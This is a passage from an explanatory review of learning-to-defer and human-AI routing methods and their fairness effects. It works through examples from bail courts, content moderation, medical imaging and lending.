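(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (expert's loss + c′).

They call this learning to defer. In their medical example, a model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is wrong even more often. A model trained with rejection learning would pass these cases to the doctor, while one trained with learning to defer would decide them itself.

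Rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer. If the expert's loss is the same number a on every case, setting c′ to c − a makes the two formulas identical. A designer who uses rejection learning therefore assumes, in effect, that the expert is equally good on every case, which is not true of a biased expert.

In the earlier worked example, the model was uncertain about 200 of group A's 1,000 cases and 400 of group B's, and it erred on 30% of these uncertain cases. Suppose the expert still errs on 15% of group A's uncertain cases but now errs on 35% of group B's. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 for deferring, the model would defer to the expert on all 600. With the expert's loss in the formula and no extra penalty, it would defer only on group A's 200.

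| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Gap in points | Error rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10% | 15% | 5 | 12.5% |
| Defer uncertain cases from both groups | 7% | 17% | 10 | 12% |
| Defer only where the expert beats the model | 7% | 15% | 8 | 11% |

The last rule is the most accurate, and it protects group B from the expert's bias. But its gap of 8 points is wider than the model's own gap of 5, so accuracy alone does not ensure equal treatment. One could argue in the rule's defense that it leaves nobody worse off than the model alone would. Members of group B could reply that the court spends all of its judges' time on group A.

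### A penalty on the gap

Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates to the loss. The penalty is a chosen weight multiplied by

½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates),

where both rates describe the decisions of the whole system, including the expert's. A larger weight makes training accept more errors in return for a smaller gap.

A penalty can narrow the gap by making one group worse off. Suppose, for simplicity, that it applies to the gap in overall error rates. With a weight of 0.5, deferring only group A's cases scores 11 + 0.5 × 8 = 15, and the model alone scores 12.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 15. With any larger weight, the best choice is to stop deferring group A's cases, which would cause 30 more errors in group A without reducing errors in group B.

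This calculation holds the model fixed, but learning to defer can also change the model. If the expert handles group A's hard cases, the model can concentrate on group B's. Suppose this cut its error on group B's uncertain cases from 30% to 20%. Group B's overall error rate would fall to 11%, and the gap would be 4 points without any loss to group A.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested this kind of specialization on artificial data with two groups. The expert judged one group as well as the data allowed, and the model was too simple to fit both. Over 200 trials, ignoring the cases the expert got right when training the model made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate, on average, than a baseline whose model was trained without regard to the expert. Versions still trained to fit every case did no better than the baseline.

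Leitão and colleagues warn that specialization makes a system brittle, because the model cannot take over if the human reviewers become unavailable. In the example, if the judge were away for a week, the court would be left with a model that had never properly learned group A's hard cases.

### Tests with simulated experts

Madras and colleagues had no suitable records of real experts' decisions, so they trained small neural networks to simulate experts on two datasets. In the COMPAS data, the task was to predict reoffending, and the groups were Black and other defendants. In a set of health insurance records, the task was to predict whether a patient had any of the illnesses counted by the Charlson Index, which is related to the chance of dying within several years, and the groups were patients over and under 70.

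Each simulated expert received one fact that the model did not. On the health data, it was the patient's main type of condition, such as a stroke or pneumonia, which a doctor would normally know. On COMPAS, it was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. No judge could know this at a bail hearing, and it let the expert identify some reoffenders with certainty. The extra information that real judges have, such as a defendant's remorse, is at best an imperfect sign of whether the defendant will reoffend.

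The first expert was accurate but had no training in fairness. It erred on 24% of COMPAS cases and 16% of health cases, compared with 29% and 21% for an ordinary model. Learning to defer combined accuracy and equal error rates better than rejection learning did. Most of the benefit was in fairness, since the expert was already accurate.

To make a highly biased expert, the researchers gave the fairness penalty a negative weight, so that training rewarded a wide gap in error rates. On COMPAS, the models that learned to defer did so less often with this expert, usually on fewer than 20% of cases, and at different rates for Black and other defendants. Models trained by rejection learning abstained about as often regardless of which expert handled the remaining cases. Because training rewarded a gap in either direction, the biased expert did not necessarily resemble a judge who is prejudiced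 against Black defendants.

The last expert was inconsistent. The researchers randomly reversed 30% of its answers for defendants below the average age in the COMPAS data, and for men in the health data. This made the expert less accurate overall than the model. Learning to defer shifted deferrals towards older defendants and women, whom the expert still judged reliably. On COMPAS, deferring up to about 40% of cases improved accuracy, and the best combination of model and expert was more accurate than either alone. The most accurate systems also performed best on their worst-served subgroup, even without a fairness penalty.

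The shift depended on the model using the facts of the case to decide whether to defer. A simpler version, which defers whenever the model's score falls between two cut-offs, cannot distinguish a younger defendant from an older one with the same score.

These results show that the method works when an expert's weakness is large and follows a recorded characteristic. If the COMPAS expert had been as accurate for young defendants as for everyone else, reversing 30% of its answers would have raised its error rate for them from 24% to about 40%, far above the model's 29%. Real differences may be much smaller. The researchers measured fairness by race on COMPAS and by age on the health data, but the inconsistent experts were unreliable for groups defined by other characteristics. Their extra errors were also random, whereas a prejudiced judge's errors would mostly be too harsh.

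### A loss that leads to the right rule

The most accurate rule is easy to state. The system should defer if

Pr(expert is right | x) ≥ Pr(model's best answer is right | x),

where x stands for the facts the model can see. But a computer cannot easily search for this rule by counting errors directly, so researchers train on a smoother substitute. A substitute is consistent if, given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the loss they had adapted from Madras and colleagues lacks this property, and supplied one that has it.

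Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer a probability, including "defer", and the loss on each training case is

−log p(correct answer) − 1{the expert was right} × log p(defer).

The last term counts only when the expert was right. Training on those cases raises the probability of deferring, while training on cases the expert got wrong teaches the model to answer for itself.

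The difference mattered in a test with photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. The model trained with the adapted older loss learned never to defer, even when the simulated expert was perfect on several of the ten kinds. Its loss on the training images had fallen almost to zero, so deferring appeared to offer no benefit, although the model still made mistakes on new images. The consistent loss did not have this problem. It also beat the Compare Confidence rule, which uses a separate model to predict the expert's errors. With 2,000 training images, the system was right 70% of the time with the consistent loss and 62% with the confidence rule.

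### Fair parts, unfair system

A consistent loss guarantees accuracy in the long run, but it does not guarantee fairness. Mozannar and Sontag also used the Davidson tweets with a simulated moderator who was right at least 90% of the time, whatever the dialect. The gap in false positive rates between tweets in African American English and other tweets was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone, 3 for the moderator alone, and 45 when the confidence rule combined them. The consistent loss did not significantly reduce the 45-point gap.

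When the simulated moderator was instead less accurate on tweets in other dialects, the combined gap was only 15 points, probably because the moderator's bias partly offset the classifier's. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because crowdworkers had labelled most tweets in African American English offensive, leaving relatively few for calculating a false positive rate. But they show that a designer cannot work out a system's gap from the gaps of its parts.

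Even a nearly fair expert can double a gap. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) points out that a system can be unfair even if both the model and the human are fair. For example, suppose each group has 100 defendants who would stay out of trouble, half of them with long criminal records. The table shows how many of them the model and the judge would each wrongly call high risk.

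| | Group A, long record | Group A, short record | Group B, long record | Group B, short record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The model and the judge both have a false positive rate of 20% in each group. If the system defers everyone with a long record to the judge, it makes no errors in group A and 20 in group B. Total errors fall by half, but the groups' false positive rates, which were equal, now differ by 20 points. This happens because the judge and the model make different mistakes in group A, so the system can use each where the other is wrong, while in group B neither has an advantage.

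### Fairness limits set after training

A penalty discourages a gap but doesn't set its size, so a designer may have to try many penalty weights to get an acceptable gap. Charusaie and Samadi let the designer state the largest acceptable gap, and derived the form of the most accurate rule within that limit. Their method first estimates probabilities for each case, such as the chance that the answer is "yes" and the chance that the expert will be right. It then adjusts the rule on separate data until the gap is within the limit.

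Suppose the limit applies to the share of each group that the system calls high risk. The rule needs an adjustment t for each group, which is positive for the group with too many high-risk decisions and negative for the other. When the model decides, it calls a person high risk if the estimated chance of reoffending is above (1 + t)/2. The system defers if

Pr(expert is right) − t × Pr(expert says "high risk")

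is greater than both the chance that the person will not reoffend and the chance that the person will reoffend minus t.

For example, take a defendant with a 50% chance of reoffending, from a group whose t is 0.1. A judge has a 55% chance of being right about him, so a rule based only on accuracy would defer. If the judge has an 80% chance of calling him high risk, the left side is 0.55 − 0.08 = 0.47, which is below 0.5, so the model decides the case itself. If the judge has only a 20% chance of calling him high risk, the left side is 0.55 − 0.02 = 0.53, so the model defers. The rule therefore considers which way an expert tends to err as well as how often.

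Charusaie and Samadi tested the method on COMPAS, using predictions that real people made for 1,000 defendants after reading a description of each case. The method could achieve smaller gaps in decision rates between white and non-white defendants than the penalty used by Madras and colleagues, but it was not necessarily more accurate when the gap didn't matter. In a larger test on US census data, a simulated expert predicted income correctly for 85% of white people and 60% of others. The system kept the gap in error rates within the chosen limits on new data, and its accuracy rose as the limits loosened.

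Like a penalty, a limit can narrow a gap by making one group worse off. The method also sets different cut-offs for different groups, which the law may forbid when the groups are racial. Fairness remains optional in newer research. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), for example, does not constrain any fairness measure, and warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could reveal applicants' demographics.

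### Fairness-aware cooperation in medical imaging

Zhang and colleagues developed PecMan, a system for hospitals that may not know a patient's group when they use it. It trains a separate model for each group, such as men and women. Another model uses the image to select from these models, a clinician, or both. A final model combines the selected answers, so the clinician's view does not always become the decision, whereas under deferral it would.

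The table compares PecMan with a version of the 2017 method that includes a fairness penalty. Each score is out of 100 and averages performance over different levels of clinician involvement. A score is lower if the system ranks sick patients above healthy ones less reliably, or if its reliability differs between groups.

| Images and groups compared | Method of Madras and colleagues | PecMan |
|---|---|---|
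| Skin lesions, by sex | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Mammograms, by age | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), by sex | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), by race | 90.8 | 92.2 |

PecMan did better on all four datasets, but the comparison provides little evidence about biased experts. The clinicians were simulated, and on three of the datasets they were equally accurate for both groups. Their accuracy differed only on the mammograms, where it was 92% for women aged 55 or under and 98% for older women, and PecMan's advantage was smallest on that dataset. Some of its advantage may also come from combining answers, because an earlier system that did this without a fairness objective scored slightly higher than the 2017 method on every dataset.

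PecMan does not need a patient's sex to make a decision, but its choices still correlate with sex. In a test on skin lesions, when it chose a single group's model over the clinician, it picked the one that matched the patient's sex about 70% of the time (calculated from the published shares). Training PecMan and checking whether its results are fair both require group labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of models to maintain grows with the number of groups, and that they tested only two groups at a time.

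### Missing records of the expert's decisions

Learning to defer needs the expert's decision on every training case, including the easy ones the expert would never normally see. Leitão and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a team of fraud analysts who have time to review only the hardest purchases. The requirement also makes it hard for a deferral system to learn from its own operation, which in the worked example would leave at least 1,400 of the 2,000 cases without an expert decision.

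Mozannar and Sontag suggest filling in the missing decisions by training a model to predict where the expert errs. In a test where they had human answers for only a small share of the images, this raised system accuracy to 96.3%, from 95.1% with the confidence rule. But they had chosen those images at random. Leitão and colleagues object that the method fails when experts have seen only cases that a model found difficult, because their performance on those cases is a poor predictor of their performance on the rest.

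A bias can also go undetected when the expert has decided few cases. If the expert had decided only 100 of group B's uncertain cases, an observed error rate of 35% would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the designer could not tell whether the expert was worse than a model that errs on 30% of them.

Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since decision-makers tend to share some habits. Pooling would give larger samples, but a rule trained on the average judge could keep cases from judges who are more accurate than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found a minority of such judges in the city they studied. Choosing among several experts requires a different kind of rule.

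The method also requires knowing which decisions were right, so the selective labels problem applies here too. For example, the training data cannot show which of a bail judge's detentions were needless.

### An expert who changes

Most of these methods also assume that the expert's accuracy stays the same. But it can change with the mix of cases, as Pesenti and colleagues found in their galaxy experiment, and with the time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

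Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for when in a session a case arrives and whether the expert's latest checked answer was right. They tested it on photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest was not statistically significant.

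Most of the improvement came from learning during training how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Removing the information about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. This information helped more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added only about 0.6 points in the reported example. The method is therefore better suited to a radiologist who tires every morning than to a judge who suddenly becomes harsher after a publicized crime. The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on time, so the experiments did not test whether the system could track a bias against one group.

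A system that has learned to avoid an expert may never detect that the expert has improved because, as Mou and colleagues note, it receives the expert's answers only on the cases it defers. They suggest deferring a few cases to check. In the worked example, sending 20 of group B's 400 uncertain cases to the expert would add about one error, since the expert would get 7 wrong and the model 6. If training had since cut the expert's error rate to 15%, the expert would get only about 3 wrong, which would be a reason to send more.

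Meanwhile, the 20 defendants would face a judge the designer had reason to think was worse for them than the model. The court could avoid this by letting the model's decision stand and recording what the judge would have decided, although judges may take less care when their decisions don't count.

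## What can be done with several biased experts and no reliable labels?

A pool of experts helps when their biases differ, because the system can send each case to people who judge that kind of case well. In simulations, this routing made decisions much more accurate. With real crowdworkers, it did better than the model alone but not better than a simple majority vote. If the same biased people also supply the training labels, the system needs outside information about who is reliable.

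The expert in the last section errs on 15% of group A's uncertain cases and 35% of group B's. Suppose a second expert has the opposite bias, erring on 35% of group A's uncertain cases and 15% of group B's. As before, each group has 1,000 cases, with 200 uncertain in group A and 400 in group B, and the model errs on 30% of the uncertain cases.

| Who decides the uncertain cases | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B |
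|---|---|---|
| First expert for group A, model for group B | 7% | 15% |
| Both experts, with cases split at random | 9% | 13% |
| First expert for group A, second for group B | 7% | 9% |

Both experts are biased, but a system that uses each where he is accurate leaves a gap of only 2 points. That gap exists because group B has more uncertain cases.

### Training the classifier and the deferrer together

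Keswani and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2021. A classifier predicts the answer, and a second model, the deferrer, assigns weights to the classifier and each human expert based on the case. For a yes-or-no question, the system adds up the weights of all those that answer yes, and outputs yes if the total is above 0.5.

For example, the deferrer might give a weight of 0.6 to a moderator who knows a post's dialect, 0.3 to one who doesn't and 0.1 to the classifier. If only the first moderator considers the post harmless, the votes for "offensive" total 0.4, so the post stays up even though two of the three voted against it.

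Training minimizes

α₁ × (classifier's loss) + α₂ × (loss of the combined answer),

where α₁ and α₂ set how much each part counts. On each training case, this favours the experts who were right over those who were wrong. The second part counts for little at first, which gives the classifier a head start. Otherwise its early answers would be nearly random and the deferrer would learn to ignore it. But if the head start is too long, the classifier wastes effort on cases that it should leave to the experts.

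Keswani and colleagues used artificial data with three clusters of points to show the benefit of joint training. The classifier could learn one cluster, and each of two experts knew one of the other two and guessed on the rest. The classifier alone was right 67% of the time. A crowdsourcing method that chose experts for a classifier already trained on all the data was right about 83% of the time, and joint training made no errors.

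Asking every expert about every case would be expensive, so one version of the system draws a small committee, with higher-weighted experts more likely to serve. During training, the system also randomly ignores some of each expert's answers so that it doesn't come to depend on one or two people.

### Balanced and worst-group training

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a larger group counts for more. Keswani and colleagues offer two alternatives. Balanced training gives each group the same total weight, and worst-group training minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Suppose 800 cases come from group A and 200 from group B, and the system could follow any of three rules.

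| | Error, group A | Error, group B | Error, all cases | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 4% | 20% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Rule 2 | 6% | 14% | 7.6% | 10% |
| Rule 3 | 11% | 12% | 11.2% | 11.5% |

Ordinary training would select rule 1, balanced training would select rule 2, and worst-group training would select rule 3. Rule 3 makes 40 more errors than rule 2 in group A and 4 fewer in group B.

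Keswani and colleagues proved that, with two groups, the solution that minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses has a gap in loss no wider than the best solution from ordinary training. Their proof also implies that the group that was better off under ordinary training does no better under worst-group training. Worst-group training can therefore narrow the gap by harming that group, as a fairness penalty can.

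### A test with simulated moderators

Keswani and colleagues tested the system on the roughly 25,000 tweets in the Davidson dataset. They simulated 20 moderators, of whom 15 were less accurate on tweets in African American English and 5 were less accurate on other tweets.

| Method | All tweets | African American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| Random committee | 84% | 85% | 83% |
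| Random committee, matched by dialect | 88% | 93% | 86% |
| Same most accurate experts for every tweet | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Joint training | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| Joint training, balanced | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Joint training, worst-group | 98% | 97% | 98% |

Matching moderators to tweets by dialect alone worked better than choosing them at random, but no better than using the classifier. A moderator who judged tweets in one dialect more accurately than other tweets might still be right only a little over 60% of the time. Each moderator's own record was a better guide than the type of moderator they were.

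Worst-group training was the most accurate method, but nearly all of the improvement was on tweets that were not in African American English. Most moderators judged the tweets in African American English badly, but the classifier already got 96% of them right, so the other tweets were its worst group. Worst-group training also beat ordinary training on overall accuracy, which is surprising because ordinary training aims more directly at overall accuracy. This suggests that ordinary training had not reached its best solution.

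The 97% accuracy for African American English is also weak evidence of fairness to its speakers, because the test counts the original crowdworkers' biased labels as correct. The results include accuracy for each dialect but not false positive rates.

The crowdsourcing method in the fourth row did nearly as well by sending every tweet to the same few moderators, who could not handle that workload on a real platform. Worst-group training with committees of five kept the 98% accuracy while sharing the work more widely.

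### Tests with real people

The results were less impressive when Keswani and colleagues used real crowdworkers. They paid 170 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 1,471 of the tweets, with about ten people labelling each. Individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 98% and averaged 77%.

| Method | All tweets | African American English | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78% | 80% | 76% |
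| Joint training | 85% | 83% | 87% |
| Joint training, worst-group | 85% | 83% | 87% |

Joint training improved accuracy for both dialects, but the 4-point gap between them remained and reversed direction. Neither fair variant narrowed it. The system did no better than a majority vote among the workers who had labelled each tweet, which was right about 87% of the time.

One reason may be that the system was trying to match tweets to biases that were mostly noise. Of the 170 workers, 92 were more accurate on tweets in other dialects, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 were more accurate on African American English, by an average of 7.1 points. But each worker labelled only 50 to 100 tweets, so chance alone would produce average differences of roughly 6 to 9 points even if every worker were equally accurate on both groups of tweets. Committees also did worse than the classifier until they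 had about 60 members, most of whom had never labelled the tweet in question.

Newer tests with human answers use photographs. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses Mechanical Turk workers' labels for pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) combines labels for the same pictures into three "experts" and adds errors so that each is good at only four kinds. Its method sent pictures to suitable experts more often than random assignment did. Neither test measures bias against a group of people.

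Zhang and colleagues simulated clinicians who were as likely to call a sick patient healthy as to call a healthy patient sick. Their simulation would not represent a doctor who tends to overlook illness in women, for example.

### When the experts also supply the labels

The systems described so far were trained on data with correct labels. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) consider a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable data. It asks a few employees to judge the first applicants, trains a classifier on their decisions, and later defers hard cases to the same employees. Keswani et al. call this a closed pipeline.

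With no independent labels to check against, the system can treat its own combination of the experts' judgments as correct. After each case, it raises the weights of experts who agreed with that decision and lowers the weights of those who disagreed. Suppose seven of nine moderators flag a harmless post in a dialect they don't know, and the two who know it object. The system records the post as offensive and lowers the weights of the two who were right, so they have less influence over the next post in that dialect.

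Keswani and colleagues analysed a simpler case in which the system picks one expert at a time. A share α of the experts always judge group A correctly but guess about group B, and the rest do the opposite. If the system starts by picking at random, its accuracy is

α + (1 − α)/2 for group A and (1 − α) + α/2 for group B,

which is a gap of α − 1/2. If three quarters of the experts guess about group B, accuracy is 87.5% for group A and 62.5% for group B. The system then rewards whichever expert it picked, because it has taken that expert's answer as the truth. Keswani and colleagues proved that, on average, training in this way does not reduce the gap.

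The proposed remedy is to start by weighting the experts unequally, based on outside information. A platform could ask moderators which dialects they speak, or test them on a few posts with known answers. A company could match applicants to employees in the same field.

The table continues the example with three quarters of the experts guessing about group B. With correct information, the system gives a weight of 1 to experts who are reliable for the group in question and 0.2 to the others. With wrong information, it reverses those weights. The figures are calculated from the formulas in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, which does not consider reversed weights.

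| Starting information | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap in points | Reliable experts' share of weight, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 62.5% | 25 | 25% |
| Correct | 97% | 81% | 16 | 63% |
| Wrong | 69% | 53% | 16 | 6% |

Wrong information narrows the gap exactly as much as correct information, but by making decisions worse for both groups. Decisions for group B are barely better than a coin toss. An auditor who looked only at the gap would see the same improvement in both cases.

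The last column helps show what further training can do. Keswani and colleagues proved that the system can discover an accurate expert whom the starting information undervalued, but their proof requires accurate experts to hold more than half the total weight for that group. The overlooked expert also needs enough weight to be consulted occasionally. The reliable experts for group B hold more than half the weight when the starting information is correct but far less than half when it is wrong, and in that case further training would probably not correct the problem.

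Weak information about which expert is better at which cases can be enough to reach high accuracy without reliable labels. In one simulation, each of two experts was always right about a different half of the cases and right 20% of the time about the rest. Starting weights that favoured the better expert for each case by 0.6 to 0.4 led to 92% accuracy, while equal weights led to 60%. Keswani and colleagues did not test weights that favoured the worse one.

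The benefit was smaller in a simulation with 40 moderators, 30 of whom were less accurate on African American English. When the starting information identified only two suitable moderators for each dialect, accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for random committees. For the worse-served dialect, accuracy was 72%, compared with 66% for random committees. The published results name the other dialects as the worse-served group, but the simulation's design implies that the labels were swapped.

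A moderator's race may be a poor initial guide to how they will rate posts, since Sap and colleagues found no detectable difference between Black and white participants' ratings of posts in African American English. A short test would be more direct, but someone has to decide the correct answers, and a biased manager would build their own bias into the test.

### Learning from outcomes as they arrive

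Some systems receive the right answer soon after each decision and can use it to adjust how much weight they give each expert. A standard method starts with equal weights, reduces the weight of every expert who would have been wrong, and picks the next expert at random with probability proportional to weight.

Keeping separate weights for each group can even out the groups' total error rates, but one group's errors could still all be false positives and the other's all false negatives. *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (Sun, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses four sets of weights, one for each combination of group and correct answer. The system knows a new person's group but not the correct answer, so it chooses at random between that group's two sets. It sets the chances of choosing each set to keep the gaps between the groups' false positive rates and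 between their false negative rates small.

Sun and colleagues tested this with four simulated experts in a population where 90% of people belonged to one group. Each expert was always right on one combination and guessed on the rest. The gap in false positive rates was 18 points, compared with 49 points for a method with one set of weights per group. On the COMPAS data, the gap fell by only 2 points, from 20 to 18, which is less than the typical variation between runs. The COMPAS "experts" were five trained models, which differed from one another much less than the simulated experts did.

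The method needs the correct answer after every decision and every expert's judgment on every case. A bail court has neither, because it faces selective labels and can't ask every judge to decide every case.

It also relies on cases arriving in random order. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (2018) considered experts who each have the same false negative rate in both groups. It proved that if cases can arrive in any order, a method that ignores group membership and learns to do nearly as well as the best expert can't guarantee equal false negative rates. Taking group membership into account doesn't solve the problem if the population is unbalanced enough. Order could matter in practice if, for example, a police campaign brought many defendants from one group to court in the same week.

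### Workload limits

In the example at the start of this section, the second expert took all 400 of group B's uncertain cases. If he has time for only 300, the model should decide the other 100, because it errs on 30% of them and the first expert would err on 35%. Group B's error rate then rises from 9% to 10.5%, and the gap between the groups grows from 2 points to 3.5.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that limits how many cases each expert receives. One model estimates the right answer, and another estimates each expert's chance of being right about a given case. A third component looks for the best way to assign a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, within those limits. The limits can change daily as people take time off, without retraining. The system needs only one expert's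 decision on each training case, which is closer to the records a real team would have.

In tests on applications for bank accounts, with nine simulated fraud analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Missing a fraud can be much worse than refusing an honest customer, and in the main scenario one missed fraud cost as much as about 18 wrongful refusals. But the system minimizes only total cost, so it could still use the best analysts' time on one group.

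Limits also protect the experts. If the platform in the tweet simulation sent each tweet only to moderators who were better at its dialect, 5 people would share 36% of the tweets and 15 people would share the rest. Each of the 5 would handle about 70% more tweets than each of the others. If tiredness made them less accurate, the extra mistakes would harm speakers of African American English.

Routing also changes the mix of cases each person sees. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, this mix affected people's accuracy. They suggest that deferral systems account for this effect, but none of the routing methods above does.

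### Is it acceptable to route cases by group?

The answer depends partly on whether a system assigns cases by skill or by race. Meta sends Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect, which is a skill the work requires. A court that chose a judge because the defendant was Black would be classifying defendants by race. American courts allow governments to do this only for a compelling reason and with narrowly tailored means. Choosing reviewers by their own race raises a separate problem, because employment law generally forbids employers to assign work by race.

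The fair variants in the 2021 paper by Keswani and colleagues and the system built by Zhang and colleagues need group labels only for training, not for deciding a case. But a deferrer that uses a post's text can infer its dialect from the words, so it may sort people in much the same way as one that uses the label. A platform could defend this as matching posts with people who understand them. That defence would be weaker for a bail system that inferred race from a defendant's neighbourhood.

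Routing can also leave prejudice in place. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that their method does not distinguish between bias and lack of expertise, although an institution may want to handle them differently. A moderator who doesn't know a dialect can reasonably review other posts, but a judge who is prejudiced against Black defendants should not keep his job on the condition that he sees only white ones. Until the court removes him, though, it knowingly exposes some Black defendants to his prejudice if it assigns cases at random.

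Random assignment also lets researchers measure bias. Angelova and colleagues could compare judges because defendants came before them almost at random. If a system sends each judge only the cases that judge is expected to handle well, researchers can no longer make that comparison. Assigning a small share of cases at random would partly preserve it, much like the occasional check deferrals that Mou and colleagues suggest.

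### A bias that every expert shares

Voting helps when experts make different mistakes. Suppose 5 of 20 experts always judge group B correctly and the other 15 guess independently. An expert chosen at random is right 62.5% of the time, but a majority of all 20 is right about 85% of the time. If the 15 instead share a stereotype and so make the same mistakes, they outvote the other 5 whenever the stereotype is wrong.

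The system can still do well in that situation if it has learned to rely on the other 5. If all 20 share the stereotype, no way of weighting their judgments will help. Worst-group training could move the affected cases to the classifier, but only if the classifier learned from better labels. In a closed pipeline it learned from the same 20 people, and their close agreement would make the labels look reliable. To detect the error, the organization would need outcomes that the experts did not decide, or a sample of cases judged by people who don't share the stereotype.

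## Can the reviewers and the procedure be made fairer?

A court or agency that cannot change which cases reach its reviewers may still be able to change what the reviewers see and what they must do before a decision takes effect. It could hide a person's race, show reviewers how biased the model is, or require written reasons for overriding the model.

The evidence for these remedies is thin. Hiding group membership from the model can leave the gap between groups in a biased reviewer's decisions unchanged, or widen it. In one experiment, people who saw a display of an AI's ethnic bias had smaller racial gaps in their decisions, but most of the reduction could be due to chance. Physicians who recorded their own judgement before using an AI were no more accurate overall. The case for written reasons, feedback and limits on overrides rests mostly on indirect evidence from courts and agencies.

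### Hiding group membership from the model

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, used a mathematical model to show that leaving race or sex out of a prediction tool can fail to make decisions fairer when a biased person makes the final decision. That person usually knows the race or sex of the people being judged anyway, and can add a stereotype to the tool's prediction.

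Suppose a lender approves every applicant it thinks has at least a 70% chance of repaying. Groups A and B are the same size, and half the applicants in each have strong files. Among applicants with similar files, group A's repayment rate is 4 percentage points higher, but the lender believes the difference is 10 points. The table shows the lender's estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying.

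| What the lender receives | A, strong file | B, strong file | A, weak file | B, weak file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 85% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Prediction that ignores group | 93% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| Prediction that includes group | 90% | 86% | 74% | 70% |

Without a prediction, the lender cannot tell strong files from weak ones and approves everyone. The prediction that ignores group is 88% for strong files and 72% for weak ones. The lender then adds 5 points for group A and subtracts 5 for group B, so he refuses half of group B and nobody in group A. The prediction that includes group already reflects the real difference between the groups, so a lender who trusts it has no reason to apply the stereotype and again approves everyone. Someone who tested only the models would have preferred the one that ignores group, because its scores show no gap between the groups.

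This argument assumes that the lender's bias is a false belief and that the lender trusts the prediction to correct it. A lender who dislikes group B and demands a 75% chance from its members would still refuse those with weak files. A lender who forgets that the prediction already accounts for group might adjust for group again, which would widen the gap in estimates to 14 points. Green and Chen's crowdworkers seem to have made a similar mistake when they raised their estimates for criminal records that the model had already counted.

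Gillis and colleagues also ran a lab experiment in which predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average gender disparity in participants' decisions. They call these results preliminary, and the results differed in a balanced sample, so the effect may depend on the mix of people being judged. In the abstract for a later talk at the Max Planck Institute (2025), Gillis says the experiment confirms that excluding protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness.

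Other experiments suggest that leaving group membership out of the model doesn't always backfire. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, a model that ignored both nationality and gender left the professionals' nationality bias in place but removed their bias in favour of women. The child-welfare score in Colorado ignored race, and the racial gap in investigations seems to have narrowed when workers used it. The results may vary because stereotypes differ. If a lender thinks group B repays less often because its members have weaker files, a good prediction from the file addresses that concern without mentioning the group. It doesn't address the belief that group B repays less often even when the files are the same.

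An agency could try both versions of a model on its own reviewers before choosing one. But the law may forbid it from using race or sex in a prediction, even if that would narrow the gap.

### Hiding group membership from the reviewer

If the lender could not see an applicant's group, the prediction that ignores group would work well. His estimates would be 88% and 72% for both groups, and he would approve everyone. Removing a characteristic from the model therefore makes more sense if the institution also removes it from the file the reviewer reads.

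Hiding a person's group, such as race or sex, from the reviewer is easier with a loan application than with a bail hearing. Even on paper, a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect can reveal a person's race, and removing all such cues may also remove useful facts. Doctors, for example, often need to know a patient's sex. A reviewer who cannot see which group a person belongs to also cannot notice that the model keeps making the same mistake about that group.

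Hiding the wrong fact can make discrimination worse. Gillis and colleagues cite research by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The racial gap in callbacks grew after employers removed the question. Employers who could still infer race probably used it to guess who had a record.

Reviewers sometimes need to know more about a person's group to judge fairly. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, crowdworkers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when they knew the dialect or the author's likely race. Hiding that information would have made their judgments harsher.

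Masking also does not address differences between reviewers. In Kentucky, most of the unequal effect arose because judges in whiter counties responded more strongly to the recommendation of leniency. A judge in a racially mixed county who is strict with everyone would still be strict if the files did not mention race.

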